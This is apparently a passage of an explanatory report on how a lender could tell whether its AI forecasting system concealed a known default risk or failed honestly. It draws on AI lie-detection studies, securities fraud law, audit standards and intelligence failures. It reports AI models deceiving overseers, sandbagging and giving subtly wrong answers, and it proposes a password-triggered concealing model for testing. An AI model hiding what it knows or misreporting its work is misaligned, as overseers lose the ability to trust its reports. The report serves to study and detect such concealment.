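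Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether the models could recognise their own false answers. They left out answers on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed, which made the task easier.

| Judge | False answers flagged (32B / 8B) | Truthful answers flagged (32B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model | 90% / 99% | 6% / 7% |
| Same model, shown the answer as another model's | 81% / 96% | 8% / 29% |
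| Same model, asked about its own last answer | 78% / 21% | 27% / 52% |
| Probe | 86% / 69% | 43% / 3% |

The larger model did almost as well as the uncensored model when it judged its own answers as if another model had written them. When asked directly about its last answer, the smaller model reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. But its false-alarm rates are imprecise because it gave few truthful answers.

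The lender can copy the better approach by opening a new chat, presenting the explanation for the 6% forecast as another analyst's work, attaching the supplier's file and asking the system what the explanation leaves out. If the system immediately points to the broken loan condition, it can recognise why the note matters. But it may have read the file carelessly the first time, so the lender should also try this with explanations written for other readers.

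### How far these results apply to the lender

Of the three studies, the one on censored models is closest to the lender's situation, because those models already concealed information before the study began. But censorship covers whole topics that a developer chose in advance, while a forecasting system might have learned a much narrower habit of concealment that nobody intended.

Some evidence suggests that models can develop such habits. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* found that a model gave slightly less detailed advice about antidepressants to a user stressed about robbing a bank than to one stressed about an exam. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some models answered harmful requests with responses that sounded harmful but were subtly wrong, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

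The lender may also have less access than the researchers did. If its model runs on a provider's servers, the lender probably can't use probes or train the model on demonstrations. It could still use methods that need only prompts and answers, but these failed in the auditing game, although they worked on the censored models. They may have worked there partly because Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes falsely. A model that always hid the truth would be harder to expose with these methods.

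False alarms are hard to compare across the studies because each measured them differently. The investigators in the auditing game judged whole models and accused three of three honest ones, then two of three. The larger Qwen model judged single answers with known facts and wrongly flagged 8% of its truthful ones. Ashok and colleagues report only overall accuracy on an even mix of honest and concealing models. They also tried an older method that asks a model unrelated yes-or-no questions, and it wrongly flagged the honest version of Llama 3 70B. If 1% of the lender's missed forecasts involved withholding, only about 9% of flags would be correct, even at the larger Qwen model's error rates.

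### Concealed forecasts of unresolved events

All three studies had either a list of correct answers or a record of which models were concealing to check against. None tested whether a model was hiding its forecast of an event that had not yet happened. Even after the event, the outcome may not settle whether a forecaster was at fault, a difficulty that *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* acknowledges for ordinary misses.

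Seven searches of research papers and the wider web in December 2026, which did not cover news archives, found no study or documented case of a model concealing its forecast of an event. The closest case is in *When Agents Collude* (2026), where a small model acting as a trader receives a tip about a merger and trades on it. In its private reasoning, the model decides to leave the tip out of its report to its manager, and it tells the manager that it relied only on public market data. This differs from concealing a forecast because the model hides the source of its information, and the manager never asks it for the probability of a merger.

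Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) gives AI traders private information in prediction markets, where prices reflect the traders' forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) mixes honest and malicious traders, and finds that honest traders' errors are positively correlated with each other (0.70) and negatively correlated with malicious traders' errors (−0.33). It measures how errors are related, not whether an observer could tell a malicious trader from an ignorant one.

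Models also make poor forecasts of their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' predictions of their own actions and what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking how capable AI agents in general would act did just as well, at 0.28. This looks like ignorance, since the models seem to have had no special knowledge of themselves to hide.

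Researchers could build the missing test by training a forecaster to ignore broken loan conditions unless the prompt contains a password. Comparing its forecasts with and without the password would show how far it was departing from its own estimate, before any payment was due. Researchers could mix it with honest forecasters that fail for other reasons, such as a faulty search or a habit of staying near the usual rate, and ask investigators to tell them apart. The forecaster that stays near the usual rate might be the hardest to distinguish from the concealing model, because one good demonstration could raise both models' forecasts by the same amount.

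## How finance separates not knowing from not telling

When a company's shares collapse, investors who lost money often ask whether its managers didn't know what was coming or didn't tell, as the lender asks about its system. Managers publish forecasts of their company's earnings, and they see orders, returns and cash balances long before investors do. When a forecast turns out badly wrong, they may have been as surprised as everyone else, or they may have known for months. Nobody can repeat a manager's forecast with one document removed from what the manager had read, so economists, courts and auditors have had to infer what managers knew from other evidence.

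### Estimating how often managers withhold

*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) examines the size of share price movements. Suppose managers let good news out as soon as they have it, partly through leaks, but store up bad news until there is too much to hide. A formal announcement of good news will then move the price little, because investors will already have heard much of it. An announcement of bad news will move the price more, because the news comes out all at once. If a company holds back five pieces of bad news, each worth 1% of its share price, the shares will fall by about 5% when it announces them.

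Kothari and colleagues found that prices fell more after bad news than they rose after good news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. According to a review of the paper, *The Effect of News*, the bad news included dividend cuts and managers' revisions of their own forecasts.

The conclusion depends on good and bad news being otherwise alike. Bad news may come in larger pieces for reasons managers don't control, such as a factory fire, and investors may react more strongly to bad news than to good. An average also can't show whether a particular manager had been withholding a particular piece of news.

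The lender could run a similar test if its system updated every borrower's forecast weekly. A system that held back bad news until it was undeniable would raise its forecasts in small steps and lower them in large ones. An honest system might do the same, since a borrower breaks a loan condition on a particular day. But the lender knows when each document entered the file, while Kothari and colleagues could not know when managers received their private information. The lender can check whether the large drops come in the week the bad news arrived or a month later.

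Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated the frequency of withholding directly by fitting a more elaborate version of the disclosure models described earlier to managers' annual earnings forecasts. The managers in their model want a high share price but sometimes face a "friction", meaning they have no information or can't report it for a reason unrelated to whether the news is good. Whether a manager has information also tends to stay the same from one year to the next.

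They estimated that managers face frictions 35% of the time and that informed managers withhold 17% of the time. Out of 1,000 opportunities to make a forecast, managers would therefore stay silent 350 times because of a friction and about 110 times by choice (17% of the other 650). Withholding would then account for 24% of silences, which matches the paper's third estimate. With the same 65% chance of being informed, the simple model with evenly spread values predicts that informed managers would withhold 37% of the time and that withholding would account for 41% of silences. Real managers may withhold less because they fear lawsuits.

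These estimates come from finding the mix of innocent and strategic silences that best fits the pattern of forecasts, not from observing what anyone knew, so they depend on the model and the data. In an earlier version that used quarterly forecasts, Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic estimated frictions at 30% to 46% and withholding at 4.3% to 20.7%. Together, the extremes of these ranges imply that withholding could account for 5% to 33% of silences. They also rejected strategic reporting for between one third and two thirds of the firms, so the model's assumption that managers are strategic was a poor fit for many of them.

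The lender still can't use the 24% as its base rate, because the figure is a percentage of silences rather than of missed forecasts, and it comes from people who wanted a high stock price.

Bao, Kim and colleagues looked for an outside sign of what managers knew. In *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, they used short interest, the number of a company's shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall. They treated unusually high short interest as a sign that managers had private bad news, and found that managers generally withheld it. Managers did so less where lawsuits were more likely, and more where they had stronger reasons to support the share price. The lender could similarly have a second model read the same files. If that model gives the supplier a 30% chance of missing a payment, the files contained evidence of the risk, although the first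 system may still have missed it.

The most useful finding for the lender comes from a study in which the motive to delay varied. After a company first sells shares to the public, its early shareholders usually have to wait some months to sell theirs. In *Large shareholders and disclosure strategies*, Ertimur, Sletten and Sunder (2014) examined whether managers delay bad news so that those shareholders can sell at a better price first. The delays were longer when the shareholders had more to gain. The study found no significant delays when the risk of a lawsuit was high or when the managers themselves were trading.

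Ignorance doesn't explain this pattern well, because managers who don't know the bad news can't time it to suit their shareholders. The lender can apply the same reasoning to its AI system by changing the stated audience of a forecast. But Ertimur and colleagues knew which motive to look for, while the lender has to guess which conditions might affect what its system reports.

### Trades, messages and dates

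Investigators usually work out what an individual manager knew from his conduct. An executive who sells most of his shares a week before announcing a loss has acted as if he knew about it. Executives also sell shares to buy houses or spread their risk, so investigators compare the sale with his usual pattern. Internal emails can be more direct evidence, because a manager's reply to bad news shows that he read it and may show what he thought of it. Investigators then use the dates to establish whether he had the news before he reassured investors.

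A lawsuit against Tellabs, an American maker of equipment for fibre-optic networks, shows how such evidence fits together. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (Posner, 2008) sets out the shareholders' allegations. More than half of the company's sales came from the TITAN 5500, a switching system almost ten years old, and the company was promoting a successor, the 6500. The table compares the company's statements with the events the shareholders alleged.

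| Date | What Tellabs told investors | What the shareholders alleged |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Sales of the 5500 would keep growing, and the 6500 was "available now" | The largest customer, Verizon, had cut its orders for the 5500 by 25% in June |
| January 2001 | Customers were buying more and more equipment | Verizon cut its orders by another 50%, and Tellabs leased extra storage for returned goods |
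| February 2001 | The 5500 was "still going strong" | Tellabs was still leasing storage for returns |
| March 2001 | Demand for the 5500 showed no weakness | Tellabs had been sending customers 5500s that they had not requested, worth tens of millions of dollars |
| April 2001 | Tellabs was shipping every 6500 it could build | Tellabs had not shipped a single 6500 |

In June 2001 Tellabs announced a large fall in revenue. Its shares, which had peaked at $67 during the period, dropped to just under $16.

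The case is a warning against relying too heavily on trades, because the timing of what each executive knew counted for more than whether he had profited. Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud* (2007) records that the shareholders accused the chairman, Richard Birck, of insider trading. There was no sign that the chief executive, Richard Notebaert, had profited. Yet in 2006 the appeals court found the allegations about knowledge strong enough against Notebaert but not against Birck. Notebaert had probably known that his statements were false, while Birck probably learned that demand for the 5500 was weak only after he had stopped making optimistic projections.

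Tellabs argued that its managers had no motive to lie, since they admitted the truth within months and had apparently gained nothing. Posner replied that Tellabs was confusing the benefit a person hopes for with the benefit he gets. Notebaert might have hoped that sales would recover before anyone found out, much as an embezzler may hope to replace the money with winnings from the racetrack.

The shareholders couldn't demand internal emails, because American courts don't let plaintiffs force a company to hand over evidence before they file a complaint. They relied instead on 26 confidential sources. Posner accepted these because many had held jobs in which they would have seen the returns or the failed product tests firsthand. He contrasted them with five anonymous sources in a case against the healthcare company Baxter. In that case, a Brazilian subsidiary had allegedly committed fraud and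 tried to hide it from Baxter, so evidence that the subsidiary knew didn't prove that Baxter did.

No verdict established what Notebaert knew. *Tellabs Strikes $7.4M Deal In Securities Action* (Palmer, 2011) reported a preliminary settlement with the shareholders in April 2011.

Unlike those shareholders, the lender can keep a complete log of what reached its model and when. But a note in a prompt is weaker evidence than an email with a reply, because it shows only that the model received the information.

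Actions could fill some of that gap if the system does more than forecast. Suppose it also manages the lender's collections and moves the supplier to the top of the list for reminder calls on the day it reports only a 6% risk. This would suggest that the system had detected the danger, as would a decision that contradicts a stated probability. The lender would have to check that the system doesn't reorder other borrowers just as often, and that the same model produced both the list and the forecast.

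If there are no such actions, the lender learns little. A system that only writes forecasts does nothing else that could reveal what it knows, and it has no savings to protect. Even for people, the absence of trades is weak evidence, because Ertimur and colleagues found that managers who were trading didn't significantly delay bad news.

### Weighing guilt against innocent explanations

Under American securities law, a misleading statement is fraud only if the speaker acted with scienter, meaning that he knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded a substantial risk that it was. A 1995 statute requires shareholders to set out facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of this state of mind before their case can proceed. *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that Congress wanted to curb abusive lawsuits but left the courts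 divided over how strong the inference had to be.

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Tellabs v. Makor* in June 2007. A judge must assume the complaint's allegations are true, read them as a whole, and consider plausible innocent explanations. The case may proceed only if a reasonable person would find the inference of scienter "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference", so a tie favours the shareholders. Passing the test only allows them to gather evidence and try to prove their claims. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to apply the test.

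On remand, the appeals court again let the case proceed. Posner considered whether someone senior knew that the statements were false or whether senior managers had carelessly repeated mistakes passed up from below. He found the second explanation "exceedingly unlikely" because the 5500 and the 6500 were the company's most important products.

He also considered innocent readings of particular facts. "Available" might have been company jargon for being ready to take orders, but that didn't fit the later claims that Tellabs was building and shipping the 6500. Sending distributors more goods than they can sell might be an honest attempt to make them work harder, but the huge number of returns suggested that the aim was to hide weak demand.

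Posner illustrated "cogent" with a man who wakes up with a pain in his abdomen after an operation. If the operation is one of many possible causes, blaming it isn't a cogent inference. It becomes one if tests rule out everything except the operation and an ulcer, and the doctor is 99% certain that it was the operation. The lender's reruns and logs can rule out other explanations in the same way.

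The Supreme Court's test roughly requires intent to be at least as likely as innocence, which means odds of at least even. A flag from the detector in the earlier example multiplies the odds of withholding by 3.9, which would make them even only if withholding already accounted for about a fifth of misses. If it accounted for 1%, the lender would need evidence 99 times as likely under withholding as under the other explanations combined.

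The lender should weigh withholding against all the innocent explanations together, because an AI system can fail in more innocent ways than Posner had to consider. Suppose the lender thinks there is a 30% chance that the system withheld what it knew, a 25% chance that its search failed, a 25% chance that it didn't understand the consequence of the breach, and a 20% chance that it stayed near the usual rate out of habit. Withholding is the most likely single explanation, but there is a 70% chance that the failure was innocent. Posner avoided this problem by treating all the innocent explanations as one, the absence of scienter.

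His argument is harder to transfer where it relies on common sense about executives, such as the assumption that a chief executive knows whether his main product is selling. The law of recklessness similarly treats a person as aware of a danger so obvious that he must have noticed it. But a language model can solve hard mathematics problems and still overlook a plain sentence in the middle of a long file. Before arguing that its system "must have known", the lender should measure how often that system misses equally obvious notes when it has no apparent reason to hide them.

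Posner's account of what a company knows is more useful for a system built from several models. If a clerk accidentally overstates earnings and senior managers repeat the figure in good faith, the company hasn't committed fraud, even if the managers were careless. Combining what all its employees know could give the company a state of mind that none of them had. In the same way, if one model noted the broken loan condition and another wrote the forecast without seeing the note, the second model concealed nothing, even though the system contained the information.

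Sometimes, though, knowledge can be inferred without identifying the person responsible. Posner argued that if General Motors announced sales of a million SUVs when it had sold none, somebody who approved the announcement must have known it was false. Likewise, the lender could conclude from a strong pattern across many borrowers that its system is withholding information, before finding out which component is responsible.

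### Forecasts and the problem of hindsight

The law requires stronger proof when the disputed statement is a forecast. Posner explains that the speaker must have had "actual knowledge" that the statement was false, and that recklessness is not enough. This rule is part of the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. A company can also seek the safe harbour's protection by attaching suitable warnings to a forecast, and the Tellabs shareholders argued that the company's warnings were inadequate.

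The rule exists partly because an honest forecast can fail. Shareholders sue after a collapse, so most forecasts that reach court have turned out badly and look foolish by then. American courts reject the argument that a forecaster must have known about an event because it happened, which they call "fraud by hindsight". Shareholders have to show what the forecaster knew at the time. The missed payment in the supplier's case is weak evidence for the same reason.

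Actual knowledge is harder to define for a probability. The system's 6% forecast for the supplier would be false in the relevant sense if its own estimate was 30%, but probes can't yet read such an estimate reliably. So if the lender demanded proof of actual knowledge, it would almost never find that its system had withheld anything.

The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present, which helps separate not knowing from not telling. When Tellabs told investors that the 5500 was "still going strong", it was both predicting future sales and describing current ones. Posner held that the safe harbour didn't protect the description.

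The lender can use this distinction by requiring its system to state present facts with each forecast, such as whether the supplier has broken any loan condition. If the system reports that the supplier has kept to all its conditions despite the note in the prompt, the lender can prove the report wrong without waiting for the payment date. The lender would still have to find out whether the system lied or misread the file, but a false statement is much easier to establish than a dishonest probability.

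### Fraud and error in an audit

Auditors have to judge whether a company's accounts are reliable without waiting for a court to decide what managers intended. They follow a standard on fraud called ISA 240. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 240* (2025), the Australian version of the revised standard, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the action behind a misstatement was intentional. It defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage.

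According to the guidance, auditors find it hard to tell whether fraud or error caused a wrong accounting estimate, such as the amount a company expects to lose on unpaid bills. This is so even when they see an opportunity for fraud. They don't decide whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense.

One of their methods is to compare earlier estimates with what happened, looking for signs of bias. The guidance warns against using this review to criticise judgements that were appropriate given the information available at the time. If a company's estimates of unpaid bills were too low in nine of the past ten years, ordinary error would be unlikely to explain this. The lender can review past forecasts in the same way, checking whether they tended to understate the risk of borrowers that had broken loan conditions. The review should include the borrowers that went on to pay, or hindsight will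 distort the result.

The IAASB, the board that sets the international auditing standards, announced the revision of ISA 240 on 8 July 2025 (IAASB, 2025). The revised standard applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year, it will first apply to the 2027 accounts.

The IAASB's fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) sets out the main changes. Auditors must design procedures that neither favour evidence supporting managers' claims nor exclude evidence against them. If the company has a whistleblower programme, they must learn how it works. When they find or suspect fraud, they must understand each instance well enough to judge its effect on the audit, though they need not pursue matters that are clearly inconsequential. Before finishing, they must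 reconsider whether their assessment of fraud risk still holds and whether they have enough evidence. They must also document their important judgements, and for listed companies the standard steers them towards describing fraud-related matters in their published report.

The board also removed two reassuring passages, according to IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025). The first required auditors to stay sceptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of managers' honesty. The board feared that even mentioning this experience might weaken their scepticism. The second allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The board called it unnecessary in a standard about fraud, although the principle remains elsewhere in the rules.

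The first of these changes applies well to AI. A system that withholds only what it knows about broken loan conditions could be accurate on every other borrower, so a good record shouldn't reassure the lender about this one. Auditors are also required to vary their procedures unpredictably, which makes concealment harder for people who know the usual checks. The lender could do the same, since an AI system may have read about those checks in its training data.

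Auditors look for three conditions that make fraud more likely: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way to justify the act. A manager, for example, may need to meet an earnings target to receive a bonus. For an AI system, which has no bonus or career, the nearest equivalent to pressure is whatever its training rewarded. The lender usually can't inspect that, and a motive found in one version may be gone after the developer retrains the system.

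A better match is the auditors' idea of management bias, which may be intentional or unintentional. Under the related standard on whether a company can stay in business, auditors must consider whether judgements that are reasonable individually lean in one direction as a group. The bias counts as fraud if managers intended to mislead, but auditors can identify it and ask for better evidence before they know whether that was the intention. The lender can do the same when forecasts are consistently too low for borrowers who have broken loan conditions. It can raise those forecasts or send the files to a loan officer while it investigates why the system produced them.

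## How intelligence services investigate a warning that never came

After a surprise attack, a government often discovers that its intelligence services had evidence of the plan. An inquiry then has to decide whether the people who had this evidence failed to understand it or withheld it, just as the lender must decide this about its system.

The classic study of such a failure is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), about Japan's attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one, sent that September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The request could pass for routine at the time because Tokyo was also collecting reports on ships in Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. In hindsight, it looks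 like preparation for a bombing raid. Wohlstetter called evidence pointing to the coming event a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory material around it noise. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, she blamed organisational ineptitude rather than a conspiracy.

### Why the evidence looks clearer afterwards

Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In 1975 he published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's view of the evidence for it, an effect now called hindsight bias. A medical journal reprinted the paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, in 2003.

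In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and judged the probability of each of four outcomes in light of the passage. One group read only the description. Four other groups each read an extra sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory 33.8% on average, and those told that Britain won gave it 57.2%. Naming an outcome as the true one raised the probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It roughly doubled the odds, and had more effect on outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

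Being told an ending also changed which facts seemed important to students. One sentence said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who weren't told an ending rated its relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those told that the British had won rated it at 5.78.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, students guessed how others who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points.

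Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a success with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also lists two failures, though these look like two reports of one Brazilian study. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), which reports that study, found no significant difference among 431 people and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all comparisons. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but an investigator can't assume it is absent.

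Suppose a loan officer would have given the supplier a 6% chance of missing the payment, as the system did. If learning of the missed payment doubles the odds the officer assigns in hindsight, the officer will think the file supported a forecast of about 11%. With the largest effect in Fischhoff's first experiment, a factor of 3.5, that figure would be 18%. The system's 6% would then look suspiciously low to the officer, who would have given the same forecast before learning the outcome.

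For the same reason, it is easy to overstate the claim that the system "had the evidence." Investigators know which note to look for, but the system received it among hundreds of pages, some with warnings that proved wrong. The lender should give the original file to loan officers who don't know what happened, mixed with files of borrowers who paid. If they also put the chance of default at about 6%, the note was a weak signal. If they put it at 30%, the evidence was readable and the system's failure needs explaining. The lender can also use a language model for this review, as long as its training data and prompt don't include the outcome. Telling it to ignore the outcome isn't enough, since models told to ignore later knowledge still used it in the backtesting study described earlier.

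### Sixty readers and no warning to the FBI

In early January 2000, the CIA knew that two suspected al-Qaeda members, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had travelled to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. That month, officers in its Counterterrorist Center learned that one of them had an American visa. In March, they had information that the other had flown to Los Angeles. On 11 September 2001, both men helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

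The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 people, including managers, junior staff and officers on loan from the FBI, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel between January and March 2000. Yet the two men were not added to the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001, after a CIA officer working at the FBI raised questions in May.

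The inspector general's team called this a "systemic breakdown" and blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and bad management. They found no lawbreaking or misconduct, but recommended that an outside board review several managers' performance. The CIA's director declined to set up the board. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan inquiry that reported in 2004, also treated the episode as a failure to share and manage information, and concluded that nobody had been in charge of the whole case. VOA noted that the Commission, unlike the inspector general, avoided blaming individuals. Officers criticised by the inspector general objected in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* that they had found serious problems with almost every charge they could check.

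One unsent message is harder to explain by overwork. On 5 January 2000, an FBI officer assigned to the Counterterrorist Center drafted a report to the FBI about the men's travel. The CIA never sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General. But the Justice Department's inspector general, in a separate report on the FBI, found a note to the drafter relaying a manager's instruction to hold off. No one his team interviewed could remember why. The same day, another officer reported by cable that the FBI had received the information. That officer couldn't recall how it had been passed on, and the CIA's investigators could neither confirm nor rule out that it had been.

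In 2011 Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, suggested that CIA leaders had deliberately kept the information from the FBI because they hoped to recruit the two men. He had no proof, and the former CIA director George Tenet rejected the accusation. The note shows that somebody decided to delay one message, but it doesn't explain why offices in several countries also neglected the watchlist, even though the Counterterrorist Center had reminded them of the procedure a month earlier. Overwork and confusion explain that wider failure better than a secret would, particularly since some of the readers worked for the FBI.

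If several parts of the lender's system received the supplier's note and none used it, the lender should likewise look for a common weakness before suspecting concealment. It should also check for something equivalent to the instruction to hold off, such as a filter that blocked the note. Like the cable of 5 January, a log entry that one component passed the note to another doesn't prove that the note arrived, so the lender should check whether the second component's prompt contains it.

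### Listening devices that nobody had switched on

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Israeli technicians had secretly planted listening devices on Egyptian military communications, and Israel's leaders relied on these "special means" for warning of a war. After one device fell into Egyptian hands, only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had the authority to activate the others (Israel Hayom, *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*; The Wilson Quarterly, 2014).

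Menachem Digli, who ran intelligence collection, told Israel's official inquiry that in the week before the war he had asked Zeira two or three times a day to switch them on. Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Zeira agreed only on the Friday night, about 14 hours before the attack.

Zeira's superiors thought the devices were already working. Abraham Rabinovich, a historian of the war, writes in The Jerusalem Post's *Yom Kippur War* that the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked twice whether Zeira had picked up anything relevant. Zeira let him believe that the devices were active and had produced nothing. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told the inquiry that his confidence had rested largely on the same belief. According to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, Dayan had asked about the devices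 and been told there was "absolutely no chatter". Zeira said he had answered the question without referring to the devices. He said he kept them off because using them risked exposing them, and because he had no doubt that Egypt was only holding an exercise. He added that they gave no sign of war even after he switched them on.

Zeira was therefore wrong about the war and, on this account, also withheld the fact that the devices, his best source, were off. He apparently had no secret knowledge of the attack, and admitted his mistake in a deathbed interview in 2025. The fact he withheld determined whether the devices' silence was evidence against war. Suppose that working devices had an 80% chance of detecting preparations for war. Hearing nothing from them would then be five times as likely if no war was coming as if one was. Devices that are off are silent whether or not war is coming, so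 their silence is not evidence either way.

Historians disagree about whom Zeira misled. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph describes a breakdown in communication among Israel's leaders in *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013). Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, agrees that Zeira misled his superiors, but argues that Dayan knew the devices were off and wanted Israel to fight defensively at first. If so, Dayan's testimony was false and Elazar was among those deceived.

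A forecasting system can mislead the lender in the same way by reporting "I found no warning signs" when its search never ran. The statement is literally true, and the system may sincerely expect the supplier to pay. The lender should require the system to list the documents it opened, then check that list against the exposure records.

### The spy who warned late

Israel also had a highly placed source in Egypt, Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a close adviser to his successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan offered his services in 1970 and gave the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, large numbers of authentic secret documents. On the evening of 4 October 1973 he asked for an urgent meeting. Late the next night, in London, he told Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, that there was a 99% chance of war the following day, according to Middle East Eye's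 *Israel*. The warning reached Israel at about 3 a.m. Marwan had said the attack would come towards evening, but it began at 2 p.m.

In an article for the Israeli institute ICGS, a former researcher in Israeli military intelligence concludes that Marwan "knew, but did not report". In mid-September, Marwan reported that the war would start at the end of the year, then sent nothing until 4 October, although Sadat told his National Security Council on 29 September that war was near. The researcher also argues that Marwan must have known of a change in Egypt's plans in 1972. Israeli analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't attack without the long-range aircraft and missiles it needed for a deep advance into Sinai, but the new plan was to seize only a narrow strip beside the Suez Canal.

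In September 2025, an investigation in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* reached a similar conclusion from unpublished intelligence files. According to the summary in Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, Marwan attended meetings from late August at which the leaders of Egypt and Syria chose 6 October, but he gave Israel other dates. The Mossad called the findings baseless.

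In *A Question of Loyalty*, Bar-Joseph examined the main arguments for the double-agent theory and found them groundless. Marwan may have given the wrong hour because he hadn't heard that Egypt and Syria had settled on 2 p.m., which they did only a few days before the attack. The Mossad, quoted by ICGS, defends him on the grounds that he supplied far more valuable information than a double agent would need to win trust. The former researcher replies that this excess was part of the deception. That reply makes the theory very hard to test, because any amount of accurate information then counts as evidence against the source.

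Many of the witnesses have reputations to defend. The Mossad ran Marwan, while military intelligence had failed to predict the war. Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* accuses Zeira of promoting the double-agent theory to clear military intelligence, his own service. Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was 'spearhead of Egyptian deception'* (2025) quotes the former Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak vouching for Marwan's patriotism.

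The latest contribution runs against that Egyptian account. الظنيني (2026), in *الوكيل الأسبق لـ المخابرات*, reports a December 2026 interview with Mohamed Rashad, a former deputy head of Egyptian intelligence. Rashad pointed out that Israel began to mobilise at 6 a.m. because of Marwan's warning, and that the troops it called up later fought in the counterattack. If Marwan was working for Egypt, giving Israel eight hours to mobilise did Egypt considerable military harm for the sake of his reputation. The timing is therefore slight evidence that he was really spying for Israel, but it doesn't explain his silence in late September. He may have feared exposure, not known the date, or been loyal to Egypt. Rashad argues that there was no deception because the information was true, but that doesn't follow.

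### A true warning from a double agent

Britain had already shown in 1944 that a true warning can serve a deception. Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, worked for the British security service, MI5. He had persuaded German intelligence that he ran a large network of agents in Britain, but the agents were imaginary.

MI5 wanted the Germans to trust its double agent Garbo after the Allied landings in Normandy, so it arranged for him to warn them just too late. In the early hours of 6 June, his radio operator tried to send the German station in Madrid news that troops had left their camp with cold rations and vomit bags. The station didn't answer until about 8 a.m., when the landings had begun. Garbo complained bitterly about the station's negligence. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The Germans kept strong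 forces there for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

His warning gave the Germans no military advantage, so MI5 lost nothing by letting him send it. A loyal spy would have sent such a message too, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1, and the message should hardly have changed the Germans' opinion of him. A long record of accurate reports doesn't prove candour if a dishonest source could have sent every one of them without seriously harming the side he really worked for. A report that arrived in time to do the Allies serious harm would have been better evidence.

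The lender should therefore check when its system's accurate warnings arrive. Suppose the system gives risky borrowers a 6% chance of default a month before a payment is due and a 95% chance on the last day, after the bank has frozen their accounts. The system will look excellent if the lender scores only the final forecasts, so the lender should score the forecasts made while it could still reduce a borrower's credit. A late rise doesn't prove withholding, since the evidence may also have arrived late.

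### Checking the source

Intelligence services use a process called source validation to decide how far to trust an agent. They ask whether the agent has access to the information, whether the information is genuine, and whether another service controls the agent. Marwan's documents were good evidence that he had access, but no one can tell from an authentic document what its supplier left out.

A service can compare an agent's reports with those of independent sources. In September 1973, Israel received 11 warnings from foreign intelligence sources, according to The Jerusalem Post, and King Hussein of Jordan warned its prime minister in person. These warnings should have cast doubt on Marwan's date of "end of 1973". The method fails when the sources aren't independent. Other agents in Britain supported Garbo's story to the Germans, but MI5 controlled them too, so their agreement added almost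 no evidence.

The AI version of this check is to have a second model read the same files, as suggested earlier. However, two models from one developer may share habits, and even models from different developers have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement on 6% is weak evidence that 6% was right.

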